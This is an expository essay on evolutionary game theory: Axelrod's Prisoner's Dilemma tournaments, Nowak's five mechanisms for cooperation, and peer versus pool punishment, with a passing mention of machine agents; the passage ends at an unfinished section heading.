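# Cooperation with and without central authority: the evolutionary models of Axelrod and Nowak, and what they mean for machine agents

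## The games, the process of selection, and what counts as central authority

The evolution of cooperation is a field of research on how helping behaviour can arise and last among individuals who would each gain by withholding help. It combines the theory of natural selection with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) asked the field's best-known question: "Under what conditions will cooperation emerge in a world of egoists without central authority?" Axelrod recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992) that he came to the question through a concern with international politics and the risk of nuclear war, where no government has authority over the players. The question also arises for machine agents, which are software systems, today usually built on a language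 model, that choose actions in dealings with other agents or with people.

A central authority is a body, separate from the players' private choices, that can impose fines, rewards or binding decisions on all the players. Axelrod studied cooperation without one, so his results show what can happen in its absence but cannot by themselves show what an authority would improve or worsen. That requires comparing his results with models of the same dilemma that include an enforcer.

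Axelrod explicitly assumes that players cannot make enforceable threats or promises, know a partner's next move or reputation, walk away, or change one another's payoffs. A court removes two of these restrictions, because it makes promises binding and its fines change payoffs.

### Three games

The standard games offer two moves. To cooperate is to pay a cost that benefits others; to defect is to withhold that cost while still taking what others provide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose without knowing each other's choice. With Axelrod's numbers, a player earns:

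| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the sucker's payoff. ("Punishment" is only the name of a low score; nobody imposes it.) The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so a self-interested player who meets the partner only once defects whatever the partner does. Two such players score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by cooperating. Axelrod adds that R must exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), because otherwise the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

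The donation game reduces the dilemma to two numbers. A cooperator pays c so that the other player gains b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. For b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

This donation game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is simpler than Axelrod's in one respect, because the cost of cooperating is 1 whatever the partner does. In Axelrod's table, the cost is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The fixed cost is part of why theorists using the donation game can often state the conditions for cooperation as a ratio of benefit to cost.

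Many real dilemmas involve more than two parties. In the public goods game, N players may each contribute c to a pool, which grows by a factor r before the players share it out. Take N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, with the pool divided equally among all five:

| Contributors among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if you contribute | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Payoff if you defect | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

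A player gets back r/N = 0.6 of each unit they contribute, so defecting gains them 0.4 in every column. Yet each player earns 2 if all five contribute and nothing if all five defect. The dilemma holds when r is between 1 and N.

Researchers do not all divide the pool in the same way, and the difference matters once fines enter. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, shared it among all participants, as in the table. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, divide each contribution among the other players only. Five contributors still earn 2 each, but a contributor now gets nothing back from their own unit, and the gain from defecting rises from 0.4 to 1. A fine of 0.5 would deter a defector in the shared-by-all version and fail in the other. (With just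 two players, the version of Sigmund and colleagues is the donation game.)

The payoffs in all three games do not include effects on outsiders. Axelrod gives the example of firms that collude, whose cooperation benefits them and harms the rest of society. In this literature, "cooperation" describes what the players do for one another, whether or not it benefits anyone else.

### Selection as copying

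These models require only that strategies that earn more become more common. The players need not calculate. Axelrod allows that a strategy may come from habit, instinct or a rule of thumb, and he applies the framework to bacteria as well as to nations. In his own short version of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he writes that successful strategies can become more common through trial-and-error learning, imitation of successful players, or a blind weeding out of the less successful. The book gives the example of a member of Congress who gets nothing done with colleagues and so does not stay in office for long.

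Biologists usually model reproduction with the Moran process. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so the population size stays fixed. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as also being a kind of imitation, since a copy of one member's strategy replaces another's.

Models of social learning make the copying explicit. Sigmund and colleagues draw two players, i and j, at random and compare their expected payoffs $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$. A frequently used rule has player i adopt j's strategy with probability

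$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

where s is the strength of imitation. At s = 0 a coin toss decides. As s grows, players almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never someone who earns less. Players also switch at random now and then, which keeps bringing back strategies that nobody currently uses. The approach remains standard: *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) uses the same rule, and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) applies this kind of pairwise imitation to a setting in which an institution supplies incentives.

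Reproduction and imitation can give different numerical results. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) examines when they agree. For every game, a newcomer has the same chance of taking over under both processes if the probability that a strategy loses a member at a given step, divided by the probability that it gains one, is the same in both. The copying rule above meets this condition when fitness rises exponentially with payoff. Under other assumptions the results can differ, so "copying" is a fair summary of the mechanism but is not enough to determine every figure.

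What does copying do to cooperators when nothing else helps them? Suppose a population of M individuals is well mixed, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that i of them cooperate. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his co-authors give general payoff formulas for this case (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*). Put the donation game into them, leave aside the baseline fitness that everybody shares, and they become

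$$f_C=\frac{b(i-1)}{M-1}-c \qquad\qquad f_D=\frac{b\,i}{M-1}$$

A cooperator can receive help from the i − 1 other cooperators and always pays c. A defector can receive it from all i and pays nothing. Defectors are therefore ahead by c + b/(M − 1), however many cooperators there are. The average over the whole population is (b − c)i/M, which depends on nothing but the share of cooperators. With b = 3, c = 1 and a population of 101:

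| Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.67 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.73 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Defectors earn 1.03 more than cooperators in every row of the table. At an imitation strength of 1, a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches about 74 per cent of the time, and a defector who compares payoffs with a cooperator switches about 26 per cent of the time, so the population moves down the table. Each player who switches to defection saves 1 and deprives the others of 3. Selection favours the switch despite this loss, until everyone defects and earns zero. Every proposal for sustaining cooperation, with or without an enforcer, has to change some assumption behind this table.

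### Stability and takeover

Evolutionary stability is one of two measures theorists use to judge whether a strategy succeeds. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better against it. If E(X, Y) is what strategy X earns against strategy Y, then a resident strategy B is stable against A when E(B, B) > E(A, B), or when those two are equal and E(B, A) > E(A, A). When the donation game is played once, defection is stable because defectors earn 0 against one another, while a lone cooperator earns −1 against them. Cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector earns 3 against cooperators, who earn 2 against one another.

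This definition suits an infinitely large population in which the newcomers are a vanishing fraction. In a finite population, luck also matters, so even a disadvantaged strategy sometimes spreads. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the whole population. In a population of size M, it is 1/M for a newcomer who is neither better nor worse than the residents. Selection favours the takeover when the probability is higher than 1/M and opposes it when it is lower.

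The defector's lead in the donation game is constant, which makes the fixation probability simple to calculate. Under the copying rule above, each step is $\gamma = e^{s(c+b/(M-1))}$ times as likely to remove a cooperator as to add one, and a lone cooperator takes over with probability $(\gamma-1)/(\gamma^{M}-1)$. In the population of 101, with a very weak imitation strength of 0.01, this probability is 0.57 per cent, compared with 1.58 per cent for a lone defector among cooperators and a neutral benchmark of 0.99 per cent. At an imitation strength of 0.1, the cooperator's probability falls to about three in a million.

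The two measures can disagree. Nowak and colleagues propose that in a finite population a strategy should count as stable only if selection opposes both the first newcomer and its eventual takeover. In one of their examples, two strategies are both evolutionarily stable by the older definition. By the stricter one, only the second is stable in populations of up to 12, both are stable in populations of 13 to 52, and only the first is stable in populations of 53 or more. Whether cooperation is stable can therefore depend on the size of the population and the test applied.

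### From withheld help to an authority with its own budget

The mildest form of enforcement is to stop cooperating with someone who has defected. TIT FOR TAT, the strategy that cooperates on the first move and then repeats the partner's last move, enforces cooperation this way. It needs no fund and no power over anyone, but the two players have to meet again. In a group, it also can't single out the defector, because a player who stops contributing to a common pool lowers the return of the other contributors as well as the defector's.

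In peer punishment, a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce only the payoff of someone who has defected. In the simulations of Sigmund and colleagues, each punisher gives up 0.7 per defector to impose a fine of 0.7. Defecting gains a player 1 in their version of the public goods game, so deterring it takes at least two punishers in the group. Second-order free-riders cooperate but leave the punishing to others. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes the result as another free-rider problem, because these players end up better off than cooperators who punish.

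In pool punishment, players pay in advance into a fund that fines defectors, as taxpayers fund a police force. Sigmund and colleagues set the payment at 0.7, and every defector loses 0.7 for each player who paid. If three of five players punish and two defect, each defector loses 2.1 under either peer or pool punishment, but a peer punisher spends 1.4 and a contributor to the fund spends 0.7. If nobody defects, peer punishers spend nothing, while contributors to the fund still spend 0.7 each. Traulsen and colleagues treat this standing cost as essential to pool punishment. Because players pay in advance, it is also clear who has not paid, even when everyone contributes to the public good. This makes it practical to fine second-order free-riders too.

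Groups can also concentrate the power to punish without setting up a fund. In the experiment reported in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), members could hand their power to punish to other members. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that players left punishment to the strongest member without agreeing to do so. They offer this as a possible origin of centralised punishment, because arguments for it tend to presuppose a legitimate authority, which somebody must first create.

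The most centralized case is an outside authority with its own budget. It does not depend on the players for funding, so second-order free-riding among them cannot deprive it of money. It raises other problems, including who controls the authority and what its aims are. Axelrod's book is mainly about situations without a central authority, but he argues that a government and its citizens are often in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. A firm can comply with pollution rules or evade them, and the regulator can enforce them flexibly or harshly; each is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation. A tax office often spends far more on pursuing evaders than it recovers in penalties, because its reputation for pursuing them deters others.

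Where central authority begins on this scale is debatable, and pool punishment is a borderline case. Sigmund and colleagues present it as self-government that needs no rules imposed from above. Traulsen and colleagues, who tested the same model on people, called the fund "police" and introduced it with Thomas Hobbes's idea of a central authority. Both readings have some merit, since the fund can fine everybody but lasts only while enough players choose to pay into it.

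The literature contains four views on whether cooperation needs an enforcer. Axelrod argued that repeated dealings between the same partners can make cooperation stable without one, and first tested this in tournaments between computer programs. Nowak argued that natural selection can favour cooperation under any of five conditions, each of which he states as a simple inequality. The view associated with Hobbes and the ecologist Garrett Hardin is that self-interested people will ruin what they share unless some power compels them not to. Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage their own meadows, irrigation systems and fisheries, held that the people who depend on a resource can often make and enforce its rules themselves.

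## Axelrod's case: repeated dealings can make cooperation stable

Defection takes over the well-mixed population because a player's move has no effect on how anyone treats them later. In Axelrod's model, the same two players meet repeatedly, recognise each other and remember each other's moves. A player can then respond to defection by defecting, so a defector gains once and loses in the rounds that follow. If those later rounds matter enough, a selfish player does best by cooperating.

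Axelrod argues that the players can cooperate without trust, messages or concern for each other. They need no central authority either: "Cooperation based on reciprocity can be self-policing." He gives the example of diamond markets, whose members exchange goods worth millions of dollars on a verbal pledge and a handshake because they expect to deal with one another repeatedly. He saw the same logic in the unofficial truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War.

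The players must not know which round will be the last. If they do, both will defect in that round whatever happened before, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. That makes defecting safe in the round before it too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. When nobody knows which round is the last, this reasoning cannot start.

### The two tournaments

Axelrod ran tournaments between submitted computer programs to find out which strategies do well in the repeated game. He recruited mainly experts in game theory for the first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980). The 14 entries and a program that moved at random played one another in matches of 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The simplest entry, TIT FOR TAT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, earned the highest average score.

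Axelrod circulated the results and asked for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. This time the entrants did not know how long the matches would be. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the contest from the surviving code of the entries. They explain that Axelrod set a 0.346 per cent chance of a match ending at each move and used it to draw five match lengths before play began. The lengths averaged 151 moves. Rapoport entered TIT FOR TAT again and won again. In the rerun it averages 2.878 points a move, close to the 3 points that unbroken mutual cooperation would earn.

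TIT FOR TAT never outscores its partner within a match, because it defects only after the partner has. Over 200 moves against a program that always defects, it loses by 199 points to 204. But two TIT FOR TAT players earn 600 points each, while two constant defectors earn 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all matches, so a program could lose some matches narrowly and still rank high if it sustained long runs of cooperation in others.

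Axelrod drew four traits of a successful strategy from these results. It is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, so it answers a defection at once. It is forgiving, so it returns to cooperation after retaliating. Its behaviour is also clear enough for a partner to recognise and adapt to. He also advised players not to envy a partner's score. The need for provocability surprised him. He had first believed that players should be slow to anger, but the tournaments persuaded him that a delayed response lets the partner conclude that defection is worthwhile.

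Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, calls niceness the best single predictor of a program's score. Grim Trigger's results suggest why forgiveness matters too. This strategy cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. In theory, no strategy gives a partner a stronger reason to keep cooperating, but Grim Trigger placed 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, last among the second round's 39 nice entries. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether their partner would retaliate, and Grim Trigger could not warn them beforehand that a single defection would end its cooperation.

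A tournament counts every entry once, although weak strategies would grow rarer in a population that copies success. Axelrod therefore followed it with an ecological simulation, in which each program's share of the population depended on its score in the previous round. Nice strategies came to dominate. A version with only three strategies shows how. Suppose that equal numbers always cooperate, always defect and play TIT FOR TAT, that everyone plays everyone in ten-move matches, and that each strategy's share then changes in proportion to its score:

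| After round | Always cooperate | Always defect | TIT FOR TAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| 20 | 14% | under 1% | 86% |

Defectors do best at first because they score 50 points against every unconditional cooperator. As those cooperators become rarer, defectors more often meet TIT FOR TAT players, against whom they score 14, and other defectors, against whom they score 10. TIT FOR TAT players always score 30 with one another.

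### How long a future cooperation needs

These simulations show only what happens among particular strategies, but Axelrod also proved a condition that covers every possible rival. Let w be the chance of meeting the same partner again after each round. It can also include a discount for impatience. A match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and two TIT FOR TAT players expect R/(1 − w) points each.

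Could someone do better against TIT FOR TAT by defecting? Its next move depends only on the partner's last move, so a defection that pays once pays every time the same situation returns. That leaves two patterns to check. Someone who always defects earns T once and P ever after:

$$T+\frac{wP}{1-w}\le\frac{R}{1-w}\quad\text{when}\quad w\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns T, S, T, S and so on:

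$$\frac{T+wS}{1-w^2}\le\frac{R}{1-w}\quad\text{when}\quad w\ge\frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

TIT FOR TAT resists both when w is at least the larger of the two fractions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 these are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3, or an average of three rounds. The expected scores against a TIT FOR TAT player are:

| w | TIT FOR TAT | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
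| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

In the donation game both fractions equal c/b, so the threshold is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. The requirement that w exceed c/b is one of the five rules that Nowak later collected. In the second tournament, each game had a 0.346 per cent chance of ending after each move, so w was more than 0.996. At that value reciprocity was bound to have a large effect, and the tournament could not have shown how the strategies fare near the threshold.

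The condition also suggests that cooperation can be made more likely without an enforcer by having partners meet more often or by making defections easier to notice. Axelrod applies this to arms control, arguing that an agreement can last only if each side detects violations before the other gains more from them than retaliation can cancel.

### How cooperation starts among defectors

A lone TIT FOR TAT player cannot prosper where everyone else defects. At w = 0.9, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are nine on average. Its expected total is 9, while defectors expect 10 from playing one another.

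A small cluster can succeed where one player fails. Let p be the share of their dealings that TIT FOR TAT players have with each other. If they are rare, the defectors deal almost entirely with other defectors and go on earning 10. The newcomers do better when

$$30p+9(1-p)>10$$

which holds when p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A longer future makes this easier: at w = 0.99 the figure is about 0.5 per cent, and at the threshold of 2/3 it is 14 per cent. Without any clustering, TIT FOR TAT players would have to make up about 6 per cent of the whole population at w = 0.9 before they did better than defectors.

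Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. In a population of TIT FOR TAT players who earn 30 from one another, defectors earn 14 from the residents and 10 from one another, so they cannot invade however much they cluster. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet, because cooperation can get started among defectors but a cluster of defectors cannot reverse it.

The calculation assumes that the first cooperators are already clustered, so something else has to bring them together, such as family ties or living near one another. The calculation also covers only dealings between two people, and reciprocity is much weaker in large groups.

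### Mistakes and how to recover from them

The threshold applies to players who never make mistakes. Suppose two TIT FOR TAT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the partner retaliates, while the first player, who has just seen a cooperative move, cooperates. In the round after that, their roles reverse. The two keep taking turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks them into mutual defection. However rare mistakes are, in a long enough match all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

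Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed two repairs. One, Generous TIT FOR TAT, answers cooperation with cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. If it forgives too often, partners can gain by defecting. In the donation game, a player who defects saves c. If the partner forgives with probability g, the defection also lowers the player's chance of getting b in the next round by 1 − g. In a long match, a player gains nothing by defecting as long as (1 − g)b is at least c, so the highest probability of forgiving that partners can't exploit is 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 2/3, because each defection then saves 1 and loses a one-third chance of 3. When two players who forgive with this probability meet, a mistaken defection leads on average to only half a further defection before cooperation returns.

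The right amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of strategies, gives it as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, generous TIT FOR TAT should forgive one defection in three.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones. If one of two such players defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperating, so the accident interrupts mutual cooperation for two rounds.

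Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against constant defectors because it returns to cooperation every other round. Nowak thinks TIT FOR TAT is better at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it afterwards. Even that second advantage depends on the payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a constant defector playing against win-stay, lose-shift averages 1.5 in a long match, less than the 2 that its users earn from one another. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as the cooperators, and comes out slightly ahead if w is below 1.

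### Rivals that do equally well

Axelrod's condition guarantees that no rival does better against TIT FOR TAT players than they do against one another, but a rival can do equally well. In a population of TIT FOR TAT players, nobody defects, so a newcomer who always cooperates behaves exactly as they do and earns the same. Such newcomers also earn as much from one another as TIT FOR TAT players earn from them, so TIT FOR TAT is not evolutionarily stable.

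Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended this objection to every pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, provided future rounds matter enough. Any such strategy has rivals that act just as it does among its own users but treat some third strategy differently. If random change introduces a few users of that third strategy, a rival can do better against them than the original does. One rival to TIT FOR TAT is TIT FOR TWO TATS, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. If some players use a suspicious version of TIT FOR TAT that opens with a defection, ordinary TIT FOR TAT falls into alternating retaliation with them and earns 23.7 at w = 0.9. TIT FOR TWO TATS ignores the first defection, cooperates from then on and earns 27. Both earn 30 from everyone else, so TIT FOR TWO TATS spreads. The suspicious players earn 32 against it, so they can then spread too.

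A change from one cooperative strategy to another does not harm cooperation by itself, but drift towards unconditional cooperation can leave a population open to exploitation by defectors. In a mixture of TIT FOR TAT players and unconditional cooperators at w = 0.9, a rare defector does better than the residents once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 per cent. Below that level, the TIT FOR TAT players keep defectors from spreading. Win-stay, lose-shift protects better against this drift. After a single accidental defection, its players keep defecting against an unconditional cooperator, so unconditional cooperators do worse among them and cannot spread by drift.

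The same objection applies to defection. In a population of constant defectors, the suspicious version of TIT FOR TAT also always defects, so it scores the same as they do and can drift in. Once it is common, ordinary TIT FOR TAT players have partners with whom they can score 23.7 instead of 9. Repeated dealings can therefore support cooperation for a long time, but they don't guarantee that either cooperation or defection will be permanent.

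### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player using a "zero-determinant" strategy can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. With an extortion strategy, which is one kind, the player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a multiple of the partner's gain.

With Axelrod's payoffs, mutual defection earns 1, so a player's surplus is their score minus 1. The following strategy gives the extorter three times the partner's surplus:

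| Last moves (extorter, partner) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from the extorter's last move | Extorter's surplus minus three times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column counts a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0. The extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling over a long match, so these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column must also average zero. The extorter's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the partner's.

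A partner who always cooperates averages 1.91 points a round, while the extorter averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both average 1. A partner who cares only about their own score will therefore cooperate and accept the lower score. This challenges the assumption that reciprocity leads to equal shares.

Extortion does less well in an evolving population. Two extorters can each earn three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero, so they earn 1 each. An extorter also earns 1 against TIT FOR TAT, which never falls far behind its partner, while TIT FOR TAT players earn 3 with one another. In a population of extorters, a newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91 while the residents earn 1, so extortion cannot last once it is common. It works best for a player who need not worry about being copied and whose partners adapt to it.

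Knight and colleagues tested zero-determinant strategies by adding the entries from a later tournament, which Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had built around these strategies, to the field from Axelrod's second tournament. Their rankings varied widely. A generous zero-determinant strategy, which accepts a loss twice as large as its partner's when the two fall short of full cooperation, came first. Generous TIT FOR TAT came third and TIT FOR TAT fourth.

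### How far the win depended on the entries

The threshold for w applies against every possible rival, whereas a tournament result depends on which programs entered. Entrants in the second tournament had read about the first, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that many of their programs would have done much better than TIT FOR TAT in the first tournament.

The original code for the first tournament is lost. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* rebuilds the entries from their published descriptions, and in this version TIT FOR TAT typically does not win. With one set of random numbers it comes fourth, with another it wins, and with a third the program by Bernard Grofman wins. The top six have similar scores, so Axelrod's five repetitions may have been too few to separate them. But this is weak evidence against the original result, because some entries were described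 too vaguely to rebuild with confidence.

Knight and colleagues' rerun of the second tournament is more informative because the entries' code survives. They repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT won about 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won about 31 per cent. Borufsen's program plays much like TIT FOR TAT but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Among the leading entries, Danny Champion's program changed rank the most, falling from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found and corrected an error in its surviving code, but they can't tell whether that error affected Axelrod's results.

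They also found that the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of all moves. They attribute this high rate to entrants who had designed their programs to resemble TIT FOR TAT or to get along with it. TIT FOR TAT still won most of the tournaments when Knight and colleagues added a few competitors. They tried every possible set of one to four programs from a pool of 209, and TIT FOR TAT won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one addition, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four.

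It lost its lead when the field changed more. With all 272 programs competing, researchers had trained 11 of the top 16 by machine learning instead of writing them by hand. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result for any of Axelrod's original entries. The leaders cooperated reliably with one another but appeared to exploit weaker programs, which Axelrod had advised against. When Knight and colleagues instead kept the original field and reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TIT FOR TAT. They note that this test was somewhat unfair, since the entrants would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

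Nice strategies have done well more consistently in later tournaments than TIT FOR TAT itself. When Yamamoto (2024), in *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, repeated the first tournament with programs written by members of his laboratory, TIT FOR TAT did not win, but the nice strategies still did well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) summarises thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies. The winners were nice and reciprocal, but also clever, slightly envious and able to adapt to the other players.

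## Nowak's case: five conditions under which cooperation can evolve

Nowak treats the repeated meetings of Axelrod's model as one of five solutions to the same problem. He argues that natural selection removes cooperation unless some specific mechanism is at work. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives five mechanisms, each with a condition on the benefit b and the cost c:

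| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | relatedness > c/b | relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | more than 1.5 rounds with each partner, on average |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | players know a partner's reputation more than a third of the time |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | fewer than three neighbours each |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | largest group size n less than twice the number of groups m |

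None of these conditions involves a central authority. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, describe each mechanism as a change to the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also find that each mechanism leads to what they call assortment, meaning that cooperators become more likely to cooperate with one another than with defectors.

### Helping relatives

A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. Relatedness is the chance that they share it by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. The gene can spread when relatedness times b is greater than c, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness times b is 1.5 for a sibling and 0.375 for a cousin, so only helping the sibling meets the condition.

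The rule follows from a small change to the well-mixed population. Suppose a fraction of each individual's dealings, equal to the relatedness, are with relatives who use the same strategy, and the rest are with random members of the population. In a large population without relatives, defectors lead cooperators by c. Dealings with relatives reduce that lead to c minus relatedness times b, whatever the share of cooperators. For siblings in the example, the lead is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so cooperators always do better than defectors, and cooperation can spread from a single cooperator.

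The donation game has only one threshold because the cost of cooperating is the same against every partner. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Taylor and Nowak's formulas give two thresholds. Defectors win when relatedness is below 1/4, cooperators win when it is above 2/3, and the two coexist in between. A population of siblings would settle at two-thirds cooperators.

### Deriving the rule for direct reciprocity

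To derive the rule for repeated meetings, Nowak compares TIT FOR TAT with constant defection in the donation game, where w is the chance of another round:

| | Partner plays TIT FOR TAT | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Always defect | b | 0 |

Two TIT FOR TAT players earn b − c in each of the 1/(1 − w) rounds that a match lasts on average. A defector who meets one gains b, at a cost of c to the partner, in the first round only. TIT FOR TAT is therefore stable against defectors if

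$$\frac{b-c}{1-w}>b\quad\text{which means}\quad w>\frac{c}{b}$$

Nowak calls this a necessary condition because if TIT FOR TAT can't resist constant defectors, no cooperative strategy can. It isn't sufficient, since populations often cycle between defection, TIT FOR TAT and unconditional cooperation once other strategies are available. Comparing TIT FOR TAT only with constant defection also leaves out the player who alternates between defecting and cooperating, so with Axelrod's payoffs it gives a threshold of 1/2 instead of Axelrod's 2/3.

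### Holding on is easier than spreading

The same table shows how common TIT FOR TAT has to be before it does better than defection. If x is its share of the population, the two strategies earn the same when

$$x=\frac{c(1-w)}{w(b-c)}$$

Above this share selection favours TIT FOR TAT, and below it selection favours defection. With b = 3 and c = 1 the shares are:

| w | Average number of rounds | Share at which TIT FOR TAT breaks even |
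|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3/5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

Just above w = 1/3, a population of only TIT FOR TAT players can resist a few defectors, but a slightly larger number will take over. At w = 1/2, TIT FOR TAT and defection are evenly matched. Above that, TIT FOR TAT has the larger basin of attraction, the range of starting mixtures from which a strategy wins. In general, having the larger basin requires w > 2c/(b + c).

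A single TIT FOR TAT player in a population of defectors must meet a stricter condition to spread. In a large population under weak selection, where the game has only a small effect on who reproduces, selection favours the takeover of a newcomer's strategy if it would do better than the residents' strategy when one-third of the population used it. The fraction comes from averaging the newcomer's lead or deficit over every share from one individual to the entire population. Low shares get more weight because every attempt passes through them and few attempts reach the high ones, which puts the weighted average share at one-third. TIT FOR TAT is ahead at that share when w > 3c/(b + 2c), which is 3/5 in the example.

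A lone player of the strategy earns less than the defectors at first, however large w is. The strategy therefore has to reach its break-even share by chance, unless it starts in one of Axelrod's clusters.

### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

Many people help strangers whom they will never meet again. In indirect reciprocity, the reward comes from third parties who know what the helper has done. Nowak considers cooperators who help everyone except those they know to be defectors. If q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, the payoffs are:

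| | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

A defector gets help only from people who don't know its reputation. Cooperation is stable when b − c > b(1 − q), which means q > c/b. Dividing every entry by 1 − q turns this table into the one for direct reciprocity, with q in place of w, so the same thresholds apply. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable when q is above 1/3, has the larger basin of attraction above 1/2, and is favoured when rare above 3/5.

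The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity match because both mechanisms limit how often a defector can exploit others. In the repeated game, a defector exploits each TIT FOR TAT partner only in the first round, a fraction 1 − w of all rounds. A defector with a reputation exploits only the fraction 1 − q of partners who don't know its reputation.

This calculation assumes that reputations are accurate. But a cooperator who refuses to help a known defector has also withheld help, and an observer has to decide how to judge that refusal.

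### Judging someone who refuses to help

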